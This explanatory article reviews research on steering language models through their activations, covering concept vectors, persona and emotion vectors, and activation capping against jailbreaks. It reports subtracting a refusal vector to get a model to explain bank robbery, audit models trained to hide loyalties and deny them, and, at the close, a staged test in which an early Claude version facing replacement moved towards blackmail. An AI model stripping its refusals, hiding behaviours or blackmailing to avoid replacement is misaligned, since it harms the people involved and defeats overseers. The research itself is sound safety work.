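UC San Diego quotes the researchers as saying that "newer and larger LLMs were more steerable". The larger Llama 3.1 did better than the smaller one, which supports the claim about size. The claim about newer models is less certain. When Davarmanesh and colleagues took the activations from a different token, the older 70-billion-parameter model scored 83% and the newer one 75%. The gap between the two in the original study may have reflected how well one particular token suited each model.

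The RFM itself accounts for a modest part of the success. On the small Llama, again with the original settings, it scored 49%, compared with 45% for logistic regression (a standard linear probe), 42% for difference in means (the simplest method), 41% for principal component analysis and 40% for linear regression.

Successful steering also doesn't prove that a vector captures only the concept. Hsu and colleagues used ten example answers per task to train a version of steering whose strength varies from token to token. On several of their eleven tasks, this method could steer a model even along a random direction, though usually less well than along a vector from a probe. The learned strengths presumably carried much of the information about the task. The *Science* study used fixed strengths, which can carry far less of this information, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about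 what a steered answer shows.

The study tested only models that anyone can download, including Llama and DeepSeek. According to UC San Diego, the team could not test closed commercial models such as Claude. The MIT News article opens with ChatGPT and Claude and refers to "some of the largest LLMs used today", so readers could easily think the method had worked on those two. It may well work on them, since Anthropic has steered Claude by changing its internal computations.

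### Other languages, combined concepts and graded reviews

Outside the benchmark, steering also carried over from one language to another. The team found the "conspiracy theorist" vector using only English prompts, but ScienceBlog reports that it also worked when the model was writing in Chinese. If the vector had captured only English turns of phrase, it should have failed or pulled the answers back into English. UC San Diego says more generally that the method worked in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge feature was also active in several languages.

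The researchers also steered which language a model answered in. For the early version, they collected prompts that asked for a translation and prompts that asked the model to repeat a text in its original language, and extracted a vector from the difference. When they added the vector, a model answered an English question in Mandarin. Every extraction method they tried worked about equally well for Mandarin, German and Spanish.

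Programming languages were harder. The *Science* study includes translation from Python to C++, and UC San Diego says that steering improved the model's performance on it. The early version used Python to JavaScript. The researchers asked the model only to restate a Python program and relied on the vector to change the language. GPT-4o rated the output from 1 to 5. The RFM vectors got the best average rating, and principal component analysis produced no valid translations. Since a judge model can be wrong about code, the researchers ran 15 randomly chosen programs that had received full marks. Fourteen worked and passed at least five test cases, and the other worked after they deleted a stray brace. This is better evidence than most steering results have, because running a program directly tests whether it works.

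Another test in the early version used Isaac Newton, the physicist, and Cam Newton, the American football player. Asked whether Newton was born in America, Llama normally gave Isaac's birthplace in Lincolnshire. With the Cam Newton vector added, it answered that Cameron Newton was born in Atlanta. A vector from principal component analysis made the model describe Newton as a basketball champion with the Los Angeles Lakers, and one from linear regression made it credit him with inventing the first baseball. The RFM vectors were more specific, but they could also override a clear question. Asked about Cam Newton's accomplishments with the Isaac Newton vector added, the model described Cam as an English mathematician who lived from 1646 to 1727, which also gets Isaac's year of birth wrong.

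To combine concepts, the team added a weighted sum of their vectors at each layer:

*h* + α₁*v*₁ + α₂*v*₂

ScienceBlog mentions a mixture of a conspiracy theorist and Shakespeare. The early version combined dishonesty with poetry, and harmful content with Shakespearean English, so that the model gave out Social Security numbers in the style of a play. Online checkers accepted ten numbers in a row from the steered model, but UC San Diego says it is unclear whether they were real or fabricated. Two earlier groups had reported that adding several vectors at the same layer did not work, and Beaglehole and colleagues believed theirs was the only method that could do this for open-ended text. They give examples but no success rate, so it is hard to say how often two concepts combine cleanly or how many could be added before the text becomes incoherent.

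The review experiment came closest to giving graded control over the model's output. The researchers gave the model Amazon reviews of household appliances and trained an RFM to predict each buyer's star rating, so the labels were numbers from 1 to 5 instead of yes or no. Difference in means and principal component analysis, in their usual form, cannot use such labels. An OpenAI model then generated a list of 100 things that people might review, and the steered model reviewed an "average" version of each. As the steering strength increased, the average rating rose from very negative through moderate to very positive.

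The reviews also stayed on their subject. One panned a Harry Potter film and another praised a student's poor homework, both in some detail. However, a smooth average does not guarantee that each review changed smoothly. If every item jumped from two stars to five at a slightly different strength, the average over 100 items would still rise gradually.

### Could a persona prompt do the same?

Radhakrishnan told MIT News that the method activates concepts "in ways that prompting cannot give you answers to". This is hard to believe for most of the 512 concepts, given the training data. The vector for fear of marriage comes from prompts that tell the model to personify someone who is afraid of marriage, so it can only capture how that instruction changes the activations. The RFM would find little if the model couldn't follow the instruction, so anyone who wants such a character can type the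 same instruction instead.

A persona prompt would probably do better, too. Davarmanesh and colleagues use their scores to compare steering methods with one another. Putting the prefix in front of the same five questions, with no steering, would show how much of the score a plain instruction can get, and the experiment would need few resources.

Tests of other steering methods suggest that the instruction would work better. Prompting outperformed SAE features on *AxBench* (2025), and the better-trained vectors in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) narrowed the gap substantially but didn't close it. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared methods on two Llama models, with ten steering goals and 30 prompts for each, and found that plain prompting was about the best overall. An automatic steering tool from the company Goodfire produced less of the desired behaviour and made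 the answers less coherent. None of these comparisons used RFM vectors, so they don't settle whether prompting would also work better in the *Science* study, but they do place the burden of proof on anyone who claims an advantage over prompting.

Most of the results outside the benchmark have the same weakness, since a user can simply ask for Mandarin, JavaScript, a three-star review or a conspiracy theorist who talks like Shakespeare. The improvement on C++ would be an exception if steering beat a model that had been asked for the same translation, but UC San Diego's statement includes neither that comparison nor the size of the gain. The language and review experiments do suggest two things about the model that a successful prompt would not reveal. A persona learned in English seems to have much the same direction in Chinese, and sentiment seems to lie roughly along a line. The vectors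 can also be used to detect hallucinations, for instance, which a persona prompt cannot do.

Refusal is the clearest case of steering a model into something it would not do on request. Davarmanesh and colleagues made the vector by attaching the prefix "Refuse to answer the following question because it is actually malicious" to the usual harmless statements, an instruction the model follows easily. When they subtracted the vector, the model answered requests that it would normally refuse. In the *Science* study, it explained how to rob a bank. The objection about persona prompts does not apply here, because the instruction that produced the vector asks for the opposite of the behaviour that steering causes. Telling a model not to refuse seldom works, because developers train their models to resist such instructions.

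Even so, "cannot" is too strong, because people do find wordings that get past a model's refusals. Davarmanesh and colleagues say only that these are difficult to engineer. Subtracting a vector avoids the search for a wording, and the same subtraction works on many different requests. But it requires a copy of the model, and someone with a copy could also remove the refusals by fine-tuning.

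## Why many of the 512 concepts first seemed impossible to steer

With the *Science* team's settings, the smallest Llama model in the benchmark scored 99% on moods but only 10% on fears. In February 2026, Davarmanesh and colleagues showed that the model does represent fears, such as a fear of buttons or bacteria, despite that low score. They kept the same model, training prompts and test questions but changed how they extracted the vectors. The score for fears rose to 91.5%, and the average over all the concepts rose from 49.3% to 94.8%.

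### Which token to read

In Llama, every training prompt ends with four template tokens: a marker that opens a header, the word "assistant", a marker that closes the header, and a line break. The *Science* team always read the activation at the closing marker. This choice affected how they made the vector, not which tokens they steered.

Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the benchmark on Llama 3.1 8B with each of the four tokens, and then with a token chosen separately for each layer:

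| Token read | Fears | Topophiles | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5% | 76.7% | 46.4% | 36.3% | 72.5% | 61.3% |
| "assistant" | 9.3% | 6.7% | 24.7% | 13.5% | 78.8% | 26.6% |
| Closing marker | 10.3% | 20.0% | 62.5% | 54.7% | 99.0% | 49.3% |
| Line break | 12.1% | 23.3% | 33.4% | 33.9% | 96.9% | 39.9% |
| Chosen at each layer | 72.7% | 77.9% | 62.7% | 78.6% | 99.0% | 78.2% |

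No single token works well for every class. Moving from the closing marker to the opening marker, two tokens earlier, raises the score for fears from 10.3% to 74.5% but lowers the score for moods from 99.0% to 72.5%.

Taking the best token for each class from this table would give an average of 73.5%, but this requires steering the model with all four tokens and grading the answers. Trying every combination of tokens across layers is impossible, because four tokens and 32 layers allow 4³² combinations, or about 18 billion billion. The researchers instead used the model's attention to choose tokens without steering.

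Attention is the step in which a layer copies information from earlier tokens into the current token's activation. For each token, the layer divides a total weight of 1 among that token and all earlier ones, and copies more from tokens with larger weights.

If a token near the end of the prompt puts a lot of weight on the prefix, such as "Personify someone who is afraid of marriage", its activation should contain a lot about the concept. At each layer, the researchers give each of the four tokens *t* a score:

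*s*(*t*) = maxₚ Σⱼ *A*ₚ(*t*, *j*)

Here *A*ₚ(*t*, *j*) is the weight from token *t* to token *j* of the prefix in prompt *p*. The sum is the token's total weight on the prefix, and its score is the highest total among all the prompts that have a prefix. The activations for that layer come from the token with the highest score.

This raised the average to 78.2%. The rule mostly picked the opening marker for fears and the closing marker or the line break for moods, which agrees with the table. Almost all of the gain over using the best single token for each class came from experts, where the score rose from 54.7% to 78.6%, so different layers seem to need different tokens for that class.

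Averaging the new rule's totals over prompts, instead of taking the highest, lowered the score for topophiles from 77.9% to 52.7% but raised the score for personas by almost six points. The researchers also tried choosing the token whose activation changed most when they added the prefix. This helped less, perhaps because a prefix changes activations for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as moving every later token to a new position.

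### Labels that measure the effect of the prefix

The second change is to the labels. The original method gives every prompt with the prefix the same label, 1, but the prefix can matter a lot in one prompt and very little in another. Davarmanesh and colleagues give the example of telling a model to play someone who is afraid of snakes. The instruction should affect its answer to "What is your greatest fear?" much more than its answer to "What color is the sky?"

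They therefore replaced the 1 with the total weight that the chosen token puts on the prefix in that prompt. Suppose the total is 0.40 for a prompt about life and 0.05 for one about money. Yes/no labels would mark both activations as equally good examples of the concept. With the new labels, the RFM is trained to predict these totals, so the direction it learns depends mainly on the prompts where the prefix had an effect. Prompts without the prefix keep the label 0.

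The average rose from 78.2% to 94.8%. Personas gained the most, from 62.7% to 93.6%, but moods fell by about two points. In one example, the researchers steered the model towards a love of Anchorage and asked where it had last felt completely at peace. It answered Big Sur, in California, with the yes/no labels and Anchorage with the new ones.

The researchers ran the other extraction methods as well:

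| Extraction method | Closing marker, yes/no labels | Chosen token, yes/no labels | Chosen token, attention labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFM | 49.3% | 78.2% | 94.8% |
| Difference in means | 42.1% | 74.4% | not applicable |
| Principal component analysis | 40.9% | 73.8% | not applicable |
| Logistic regression | 44.6% | 69.7% | not reported |
| Linear regression | 40.2% | 50.8% | 83.5% |

The choice of token mattered far more than the RFM did. With the chosen tokens, a plain difference in means scored 74.4%, 25 points more than the RFM at the closing marker and 4 points less than the RFM with the same tokens. The RFM's larger advantage over difference in means is that it can use graded labels. Linear regression can use them too, and it gained more from them than the RFM did.

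### Which layers to steer

The third change is a way of choosing layers. Each layer has several parts, called heads, that each calculate their own set of attention weights. For each head, the researchers add up the weight that the chosen token puts on the prefix. They then use a permutation test to check whether this total is unusually high. They shuffle the weights among the prompt's tokens 500 times, leaving out the chosen token and the first token, which tends to receive a lot of weight whatever it is. Each time, they add up the weight that lands on the prefix. If at most five of the 500 shuffles (1%) give a total at least as high as the real one, they count the result as significant.

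A layer's "concept enrichment score" is the average number of significant results across heads and prompts. To test the scores, the researchers steered 25 random concepts, five from each class, using either only the highest-scoring layers or only the lowest-scoring ones. Steering the high-scoring layers worked much better.

Choosing which layers to steer did not contribute to the 94.8%. For the small Llama, steering all the layers worked best, so the researchers steered every layer except the first, as the *Science* team had done. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers, steering around 70 worked best, though steering about half of them worked roughly as well. Choosing layers may therefore be more useful for shrinking the intervention than for making more concepts steerable.

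The scores also show roughly where each model uses the prefix. In the small Llama, they are highest between layers 5 and 20 and close to zero at both ends. Fears, moods and topophiles have similar patterns, while experts and personas vary more from one concept to another. In the larger models, only a small share of the layers score highly. These layers are towards the front in Llama 3.3 70B but towards the back in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. For personas and topophiles, Llama 3.3 70B has a second group of high-scoring layers, around 65 to 75.

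Attention shows only where a token takes information from the prefix. A later layer may turn that information into a persona, so the attention results don't establish where the models store the concepts. Successful steering with one vector is also not enough to show that the model represents the concept along that direction. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) tested five traits on two models and found that many different vectors have the same effect on the output.

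### How far to trust the 95%

The 94.8% is for the smallest Llama only. On the older 70-billion-parameter model, the attention labels lowered the average from 83.0% to 72.5%. With three times as many training prompts and some rescaling of the data, they reached 84.3%, about the same as yes/no labels. The attention labels raised the newer 70-billion-parameter model's average from 74.7% to 83.0%, and to 85.9% with the extra prompts. The smallest model therefore scored highest of the three, although it had scored lowest with the original settings. The *Science* team's observation that larger models were more steerable may partly reflect how they extracted the vectors.

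The benchmark keeps the best answer from several steering strengths, and the researchers tried ten strengths with the attention labels but only six with the yes/no labels. The extra attempts could have produced some of the gain. But when the researchers ran the yes/no labels over the longer range too, the average stayed at about 78%, so the gain does seem to come from the attention labels. This check also gives an idea of the noise in the benchmark. Adding strengths should never lower a best-of score, yet the score for topophiles fell from 78% to 73%, so differences of a few points between methods probably mean little. Hsu and colleagues also warn that a strength that works on the test questions may fail on new ones, even after an exhaustive search.

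Another source of uncertainty is GPT-4o, which judges whether each answer fits the concept. In one of the printed improvements, the model steered towards a fear of bacteria now describes tapeworms in contaminated water. This is much closer than its earlier answer about a never-ending nightmare, but tapeworms are animals, not bacteria. When steered towards a love of the city of Columbus, the model said it wanted to become a master explorer, apparently confusing the city with Christopher Columbus. Whether such answers count depends on how strict the judge is. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that a judge model may give some credit to words only weakly related to a concept, and *SteerCheck* (2026), which compared automatic grading with human ratings, reports a case in which the automatic judge was badly calibrated.

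The judge also doesn't measure what else steering changes. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods and found that those that produced the intended behaviour more reliably also tended to cause more side effects. Some of the improvement on the 512 concepts may also have come with more side effects, which the benchmark would not detect.

The most important limit for finding hidden traits is that prompts can evoke all 512 concepts. The method needs a prefix that names the concept, and its choice of token and its labels both depend on attention to that prefix. A 95% success rate on such concepts doesn't measure how often the method would find a bias nobody has thought to name, or one the model doesn't show when prompted to.

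### What a failed attempt says about a model

MIT News describes the *Science* method as a way to test whether a model contains hidden biases, personalities or moods. In such a test, failures matter as much as successes, because an auditor who fails to steer a model towards a bias would like to conclude that the bias is absent.

Suppose the auditor starts out thinking it equally likely that the model has the concept or lacks it. Suppose also that steering never works when the concept is absent. If steering works 10.3% of the time when the concept is present, which was the score for fears at the closing marker, then after one failure the probability that the model has the concept is 0.897 / (0.897 + 1), or about 47%, only slightly below the initial 50%. If steering works 91.5% of the time when the concept is present, the same failure lowers the probability to about 8%.

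A failure is therefore informative only if the auditor knows that the method usually works on that kind of concept in that model. The auditor can check this by first trying the method on similar concepts that the model clearly has. The auditor can't assume that results from another model will carry over. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) points out that models differ in the template tokens that surround a prompt, and this can change which token is best to read.

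Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find. They studied 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, on three models. The best layer differed from concept to concept, so a test that uses one layer for all of them can make some look impossible to steer. A search program tried up to 50 combinations of layer and strength for each concept. It needed about 14 attempts on average to get within 5% of the best result it found, or about 8 when limited to the 15 layers where the direction was most consistent across training examples. Even after the search, some concepts could not be steered as well as others, especially those whose direction changed from one question to the next.

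*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) attributes more of the failures to the models. In the most common type it identifies, which makes up 30% to 90% of failures, the activation has a negative score along the steering vector. The paper takes this to mean that the model does not encode the concept for that prompt. But the score also depends on the vector, so if the researchers had extracted a poor one, for instance from the wrong token, a negative score would be weak evidence that the concept was missing. In another 10% to 35% of failures, the intended word was the model's second to fifth choice, so a slightly more lenient test would have counted these as successes.

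The best evidence on audits comes from models whose hidden behaviours are known. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have behaviours such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to deny them when asked. They then gave an AI investigator various tools to uncover them. The investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone. Its success rate fell to 22.3% when it could also steer the model towards honesty, using a vector read at the last token of layer 40.

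An auditor relying on this tool would have missed most of the behaviours. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, made an honesty vector differently, by averaging activations over whole answers, and applied it only to tokens that scored as dishonest. They report that this doubled the rate at which they discovered hidden behaviours on the same benchmark. Because they changed both the vector and how they applied it, their result doesn't show which change helped, but it suggests that the tool caused the earlier failure.

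## Character traits and moods: persona vectors and emotion vectors

The researchers who steered towards 512 concepts, including moods and personas, took each vector from the moment just before the model began its answer. For character traits, researchers more often take the vector from the answers themselves. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey introduced this method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), which focuses on three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts). Other researchers have since mapped hundreds of roles in the same way, and Anthropic has used a similar method for emotions in one of its Claude models. Much of this work measures behaviour as well as tone, including blackmail, cheating on tests and helping with crimes.

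### From the name of a trait to a vector

The method's only input is a plain-language description of the trait, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. A language model uses the description to write pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions placed ahead of a conversation), questions likely to bring out the trait, and a rubric for scoring the answers. *Steering at the Source* (2026) prints some of the prompts, including a pair for evil in which one calls for answers focused on "harming people and causing suffering" and the other for answers that are ethical and helpful. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which adapts the method to models without chat training, uses five such pairs per trait, with 20 questions for making the vector and 20 others for testing it.

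*Shifting the Gradient* (Grant, Gillioz et al., 2026) describes the remaining steps. The model answers the questions under both kinds of prompt, and a judge model discards answers that don't show what the prompt asked for. The researchers then calculate the difference in mean activations between the two sets of answers at each layer, averaging over every answer token.

The trait is measured from the model's answers to 20 new questions, each asked ten times. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scores every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and separately for coherence.

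The prompts need not be very well written. *PERSONA* (2026) reports a score of 9.60 on a personality benchmark when Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote them and 8.93 when a model with about a billion parameters did. But the model under study has to produce examples of the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of 53 traits in two open models, reports that one of them, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt. That left nothing to average, so the researchers took the vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model and tried it on the original. The worst traits may therefore be the hardest to extract from a well-trained model.

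A persona vector can also be used to score a text, as in the three-number example at the start. *Neural Transparency* (2025) tested this with system prompts that set each trait at one of five levels. The scores generally rose with the level, but the relationship was weak for hallucination, perhaps because whether an answer is invented depends on the facts as well as on the manner of answering. Hallucination is also the difficult trait in several of the experiments below.

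### Subtracting a trait while the model runs

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) subtracted the sycophancy and hallucination vectors from three open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Trait scores began between 4% and 34%, and all were below 6% at the highest steering strength. Coherence at that strength stayed above 89%, except when they subtracted the hallucination vector from Llama 3.1 8B, where it fell to 40%.

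Those starting scores were low, so there wasn't much of either trait to remove. The researchers tested only the traits and coherence in this condition, so the results don't show how subtraction affects a model's knowledge. They cite a follow-up in which Chen and Arditi recommend using the vector during fine-tuning instead, because the model then keeps its score on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

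### Predicting what fine-tuning will do to a model's character

Fine-tuning can change a model's character as a side effect. Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on questions with malicious answers. In one example, a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, and the answer recommends gaslighting them and isolating them from other people. After three passes through this data, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil on new questions, and its average activation had moved 5.7 units along the evil vector. A developer could detect the change by tracking this shift, without grading any answers, which is partly why Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors.

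They also proposed screening the data before training. If the answers in a dataset score higher on the evil vector than the answers the model would have written to the same questions, training on that dataset should push the model towards evil. Comparing the answers one at a time can flag individual examples for removal. As with the 512 concepts, someone has to name the trait before the method can screen for it.

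Grant and colleagues tested a related forecast by calculating, before any training, which way the data would push the model's activations. The evil data pushed them along the evil vector, as expected. The sycophancy data pushed them very slightly against the sycophancy vector, yet training on it still produced a sycophancy score of 94.1. A developer who relied on this forecast alone would have judged the sycophancy data safe.

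### Why adding a bad trait during training can reduce it

Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, in which researchers add the evil vector to the model's activations throughout fine-tuning and stop when training ends. In Grant and colleagues' experiment, this lowered the final evil score from 91.7 to 33.3, even though adding the vector seems likely to make the model worse. On a milder version of the data, the score fell from 34.3 to 1.3.

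A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's evil score is 0 and the training answers would be most likely at a score of 5. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters until the model reaches 5 by itself. If researchers use the vector to add 5 during training, the score is already 5, so training leaves the parameters unchanged, and the score returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If they add 8, training lowers the model's own contribution to −3 to bring the total down to 5. Without the vector, the model is then less evil than it started.

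Grant and colleagues' measurements resemble the last case. When they added the vector at a strength of 2, training pushed the activations away from evil. After training, with the vector removed, the model's average activation along the evil direction was 7.0 units lower than the original model's. This would also explain why the method can reduce a trait that a model already has. The researchers took a model they had already made evil and trained it further on the same data. Training with the vector left it 61 points less evil than training without it.

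A random vector of the same size left 98% of the evil score in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95%. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present, as if it were a cue. If that were true, any vector should work. Cues do have some influence, since most of the remaining evil disappeared when the researchers tested the model with a system prompt they hadn't used in training.

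They also altered the training signal without adding any vector. When they forced the signal's component along the evil direction to point away from evil, one pass through the evil data produced a score of 0.5 instead of 90.0. When they forced it to point towards evil, even harmless data produced a score of 97.7. Removing the component altogether barely helped, leaving a score of 89.6, so the model can evidently learn the trait through other directions too. That is one reason to treat the one-number example as a partial explanation. Another is that the protected model still scored 33.3 for evil, although its activations lay further from evil than the original model's.

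Grant and colleagues found that the vector reduced the model's errors on the training data only at strengths up to 1. At a strength of 2, the errors were larger than with no vector, yet the protection kept improving, with evil scores of 63.3 at a strength of 1, 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. A common account is that the vector "explains away" the evil in the data, so the model makes smaller errors and has less to learn. That account fits inoculation prompting better, where researchers instruct the model to show the bad trait during training and leave the instruction out afterwards. The instruction reduced the errors and protected the model about as well as the vector at a strength of 2, but it did much less to remove a trait the model already had.

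### What the protection costs

The evil vector also interferes with learning other things from the same data. Grant and colleagues rewrote the evil answers in capital letters, a harmless habit the model should learn. When trained without the vector, the model wrote 99.4% of its letters as capitals. With the vector at a strength of 2, this fell to 50.8%, and at strengths of 3 or more, the vector blocked the capitals as well as nearly all the evil behavior.

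In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off more broadly, using nine datasets that each taught one wanted and one unwanted trait. One dataset contained dangerous advice about extreme sports written in French, and the aim was for the model to learn the French but not the recklessness. Of the four existing methods they tried, preventative steering and inoculation prompting gave the best compromises. In their own method, they train a small removable set of extra parameters to show the unwanted trait, then attach it during fine-tuning in place of the vector. This did better on average, but the uncertainty was too wide to say by how much. Preventative steering had one clear advantage over prompting, which was that it worked in two of three cases where no instruction could make the model show the unwanted trait.

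General ability survives well by the usual measures. Tang and colleagues added sycophancy and hallucination vectors during fine-tuning at strengths from 0 to 3, and MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points within any series. Coherence hardly changed either. The models' willingness to answer harmful requests changed a great deal, however. The table compares models fine-tuned on hallucination data with no vector and with the hallucination vector at a strength of 3:

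| Model | Hallucination score with the vector | Harmful requests answered, no vector | Harmful requests answered, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

The vector was meant to prevent hallucination, but it was much better at restoring refusals. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged the models' refusals, and the vector may mostly have counteracted that damage. This side effect was welcome, but the sycophancy vector had mixed effects on safety. The share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while another safety benchmark improved slightly. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but falls of 39 to 85 points are unlikely to be. A developer who checked only MMLU and coherence would have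 missed these falls.

### The direction that separates the Assistant from other characters

Chen and colleagues made vectors for traits they had chosen in advance. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead collected vectors for a wide range of characters and looked for the main way they differed. They had three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to ghost and leviathan. For each role, a model answered 240 questions under five prompts, giving 1,200 answers. A judge model sorted the answers by whether the model had taken on the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged each model's activations over the answers in which it had fully or partly taken on the role. Some roles had separate vectors for full and partial role-play, so each model had between 377 and 463 role vectors.

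Principal component analysis then found the axis along which these vectors varied most. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at one end, and bards, ghosts and hermits were at the other. The order of the roles along this axis was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The helpful character that developers train a chat model to play, which the researchers call the Assistant, was almost at the extreme of this axis but somewhere in the middle of the other axes the analysis found.

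For their experiments, the researchers defined the Assistant Axis more simply, as the average activation when the model answers normally minus the average over all the roles it fully played. They recommend this definition, another difference in means, over the principal component because activations in another model might vary most along a different direction.

Steering away from the Assistant made the models more willing to take a role literally. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical, theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant helped against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. The researchers tested 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play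 a character likely to comply, such as an extremist. Without steering, these got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Steering reduced that rate considerably, mostly because the models redirected the conversation to something harmless.

The axis seems to exist before chat training. The researchers took it from two chat models and added it to the versions not yet trained for chat. Those versions began to describe themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people, and mentioned religious purposes less often. Chat training may therefore build the Assistant largely from human characters that the model had already learned from its training text.

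*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) applies the role vectors that Lu and colleagues released to sycophancy and reports that they rival vectors made specifically for that trait.

### Drift in long conversations

Lu and colleagues then recorded the models' positions on the axis during conversations of up to 15 turns. Three other models took turns playing the user, with 100 conversations on each topic. The models stayed close to the Assistant when the topic was coding or writing. They moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

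The researchers call this persona drift, but their analysis suggests it is more an immediate response to the user's latest message than a slow slide. The content of that message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Requests for checklists, edits or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience moved it away. A conversation can still move a model far, because each message builds on the last, but one practical question may bring it most of the way back. In one example, Qwen had been playing a broker of illegal information. After a few ordinary questions about investing, it refused the next harmful request about half the time.

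In one experiment, Qwen played a role in its first answer and was then asked a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the Assistant, the more likely it was to comply. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. One reason it wasn't stronger is that the axis measures how far the model has moved from its usual character, and the new character may be harmless. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

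### Capping instead of pushing

A constant push towards the Assistant would affect every token, including those where the model is already behaving normally. Lu and colleagues therefore set a minimum score on the axis and intervened only when an activation fell below it. They call this activation capping, although it sets a floor:

*h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* · *v* is the activation's score on the axis and τ is the floor. Suppose the floor is 3. An activation that scores 5 is 2 above the floor. The minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the formula leaves the activation unchanged. An activation that scores 1 is 2 below the floor, so the formula adds 2*v* and raises the score to 3. Ordinary steering with a strength of 2 would move the scores to 7 and 3. Clamping, which Anthropic used on the Golden Gate Bridge feature, would set both scores to the same value.

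The researchers set the floor near the score of a typical Assistant answer. They had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. They chose 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, in the middle to later part of each model. With these settings, harmful answers to the jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence stayed about the same, and a few rose slightly. But the researchers chose the settings by comparing many combinations on the same jailbreaks and ability tests, so results on new tests would probably be somewhat less favourable.

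They also replayed some troubling conversations with simulated users, this time with capping switched on. In one, a user came to believe that they were uncovering a new kind of mind inside Qwen and mentioned that their family was worried. Without capping, Qwen replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." With capping, it hedged and did not encourage the belief. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind, but with capping it treated the conversation as a suicidal crisis and suggested that the user turn to other people. These are individual cases, and the user's messages stayed the same even where the model's answers changed. None of the three models was among the most capable at the time, and the researchers had switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning.

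A vector that works well for addition may not be the best one for capping. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) therefore trains a separate vector for each operation.

### How Anthropic found emotion vectors in Claude

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far more capable than the models in the persona experiments. The researchers began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm", "desperate" and "spiteful". For each word, they had Claude write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, about a character who felt that emotion. They told Claude not to use the word itself or any direct synonym.

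The researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion, they averaged the results over all its stories and subtracted the mean across emotions. Finally, they removed from the resulting vectors the main directions in which activations varied across a set of neutral dialogues, since that variation had nothing to do with emotion. Most of the results come from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

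The vectors responded to situations as well as to emotional language. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Two versions of the message differed only in the dose, 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams. The "terrified" vector was about equally active for both in the early layers, but much more active for the dangerous dose in the later layers. The "surprised" vector rose sharply when Claude detected that a user had forgotten to attach a contract. The "desperate" vector rose when Claude noted, during a long coding job, how much of its token allowance it had used.

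These activations were mostly short-lived. They tracked whichever emotion mattered for the next few words, whether it belonged to the user, to Claude or to a character in a story. The researchers looked for a lasting emotional state tied to the Assistant and didn't find one, though one could exist in a form their probes would miss.

They then tested whether the vectors affected Claude's choices. They asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, then ranked the activities with Elo ratings, the system used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. Adding the "blissful" vector while Claude read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303.

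### Desperation, calm and misconduct

The best-known results come from a staged scenario in which Claude plays an email assistant at a company. It learns from the emails that it will soon be replaced and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an early version of Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognised the scenario as a test so often that it did not attempt blackmail.

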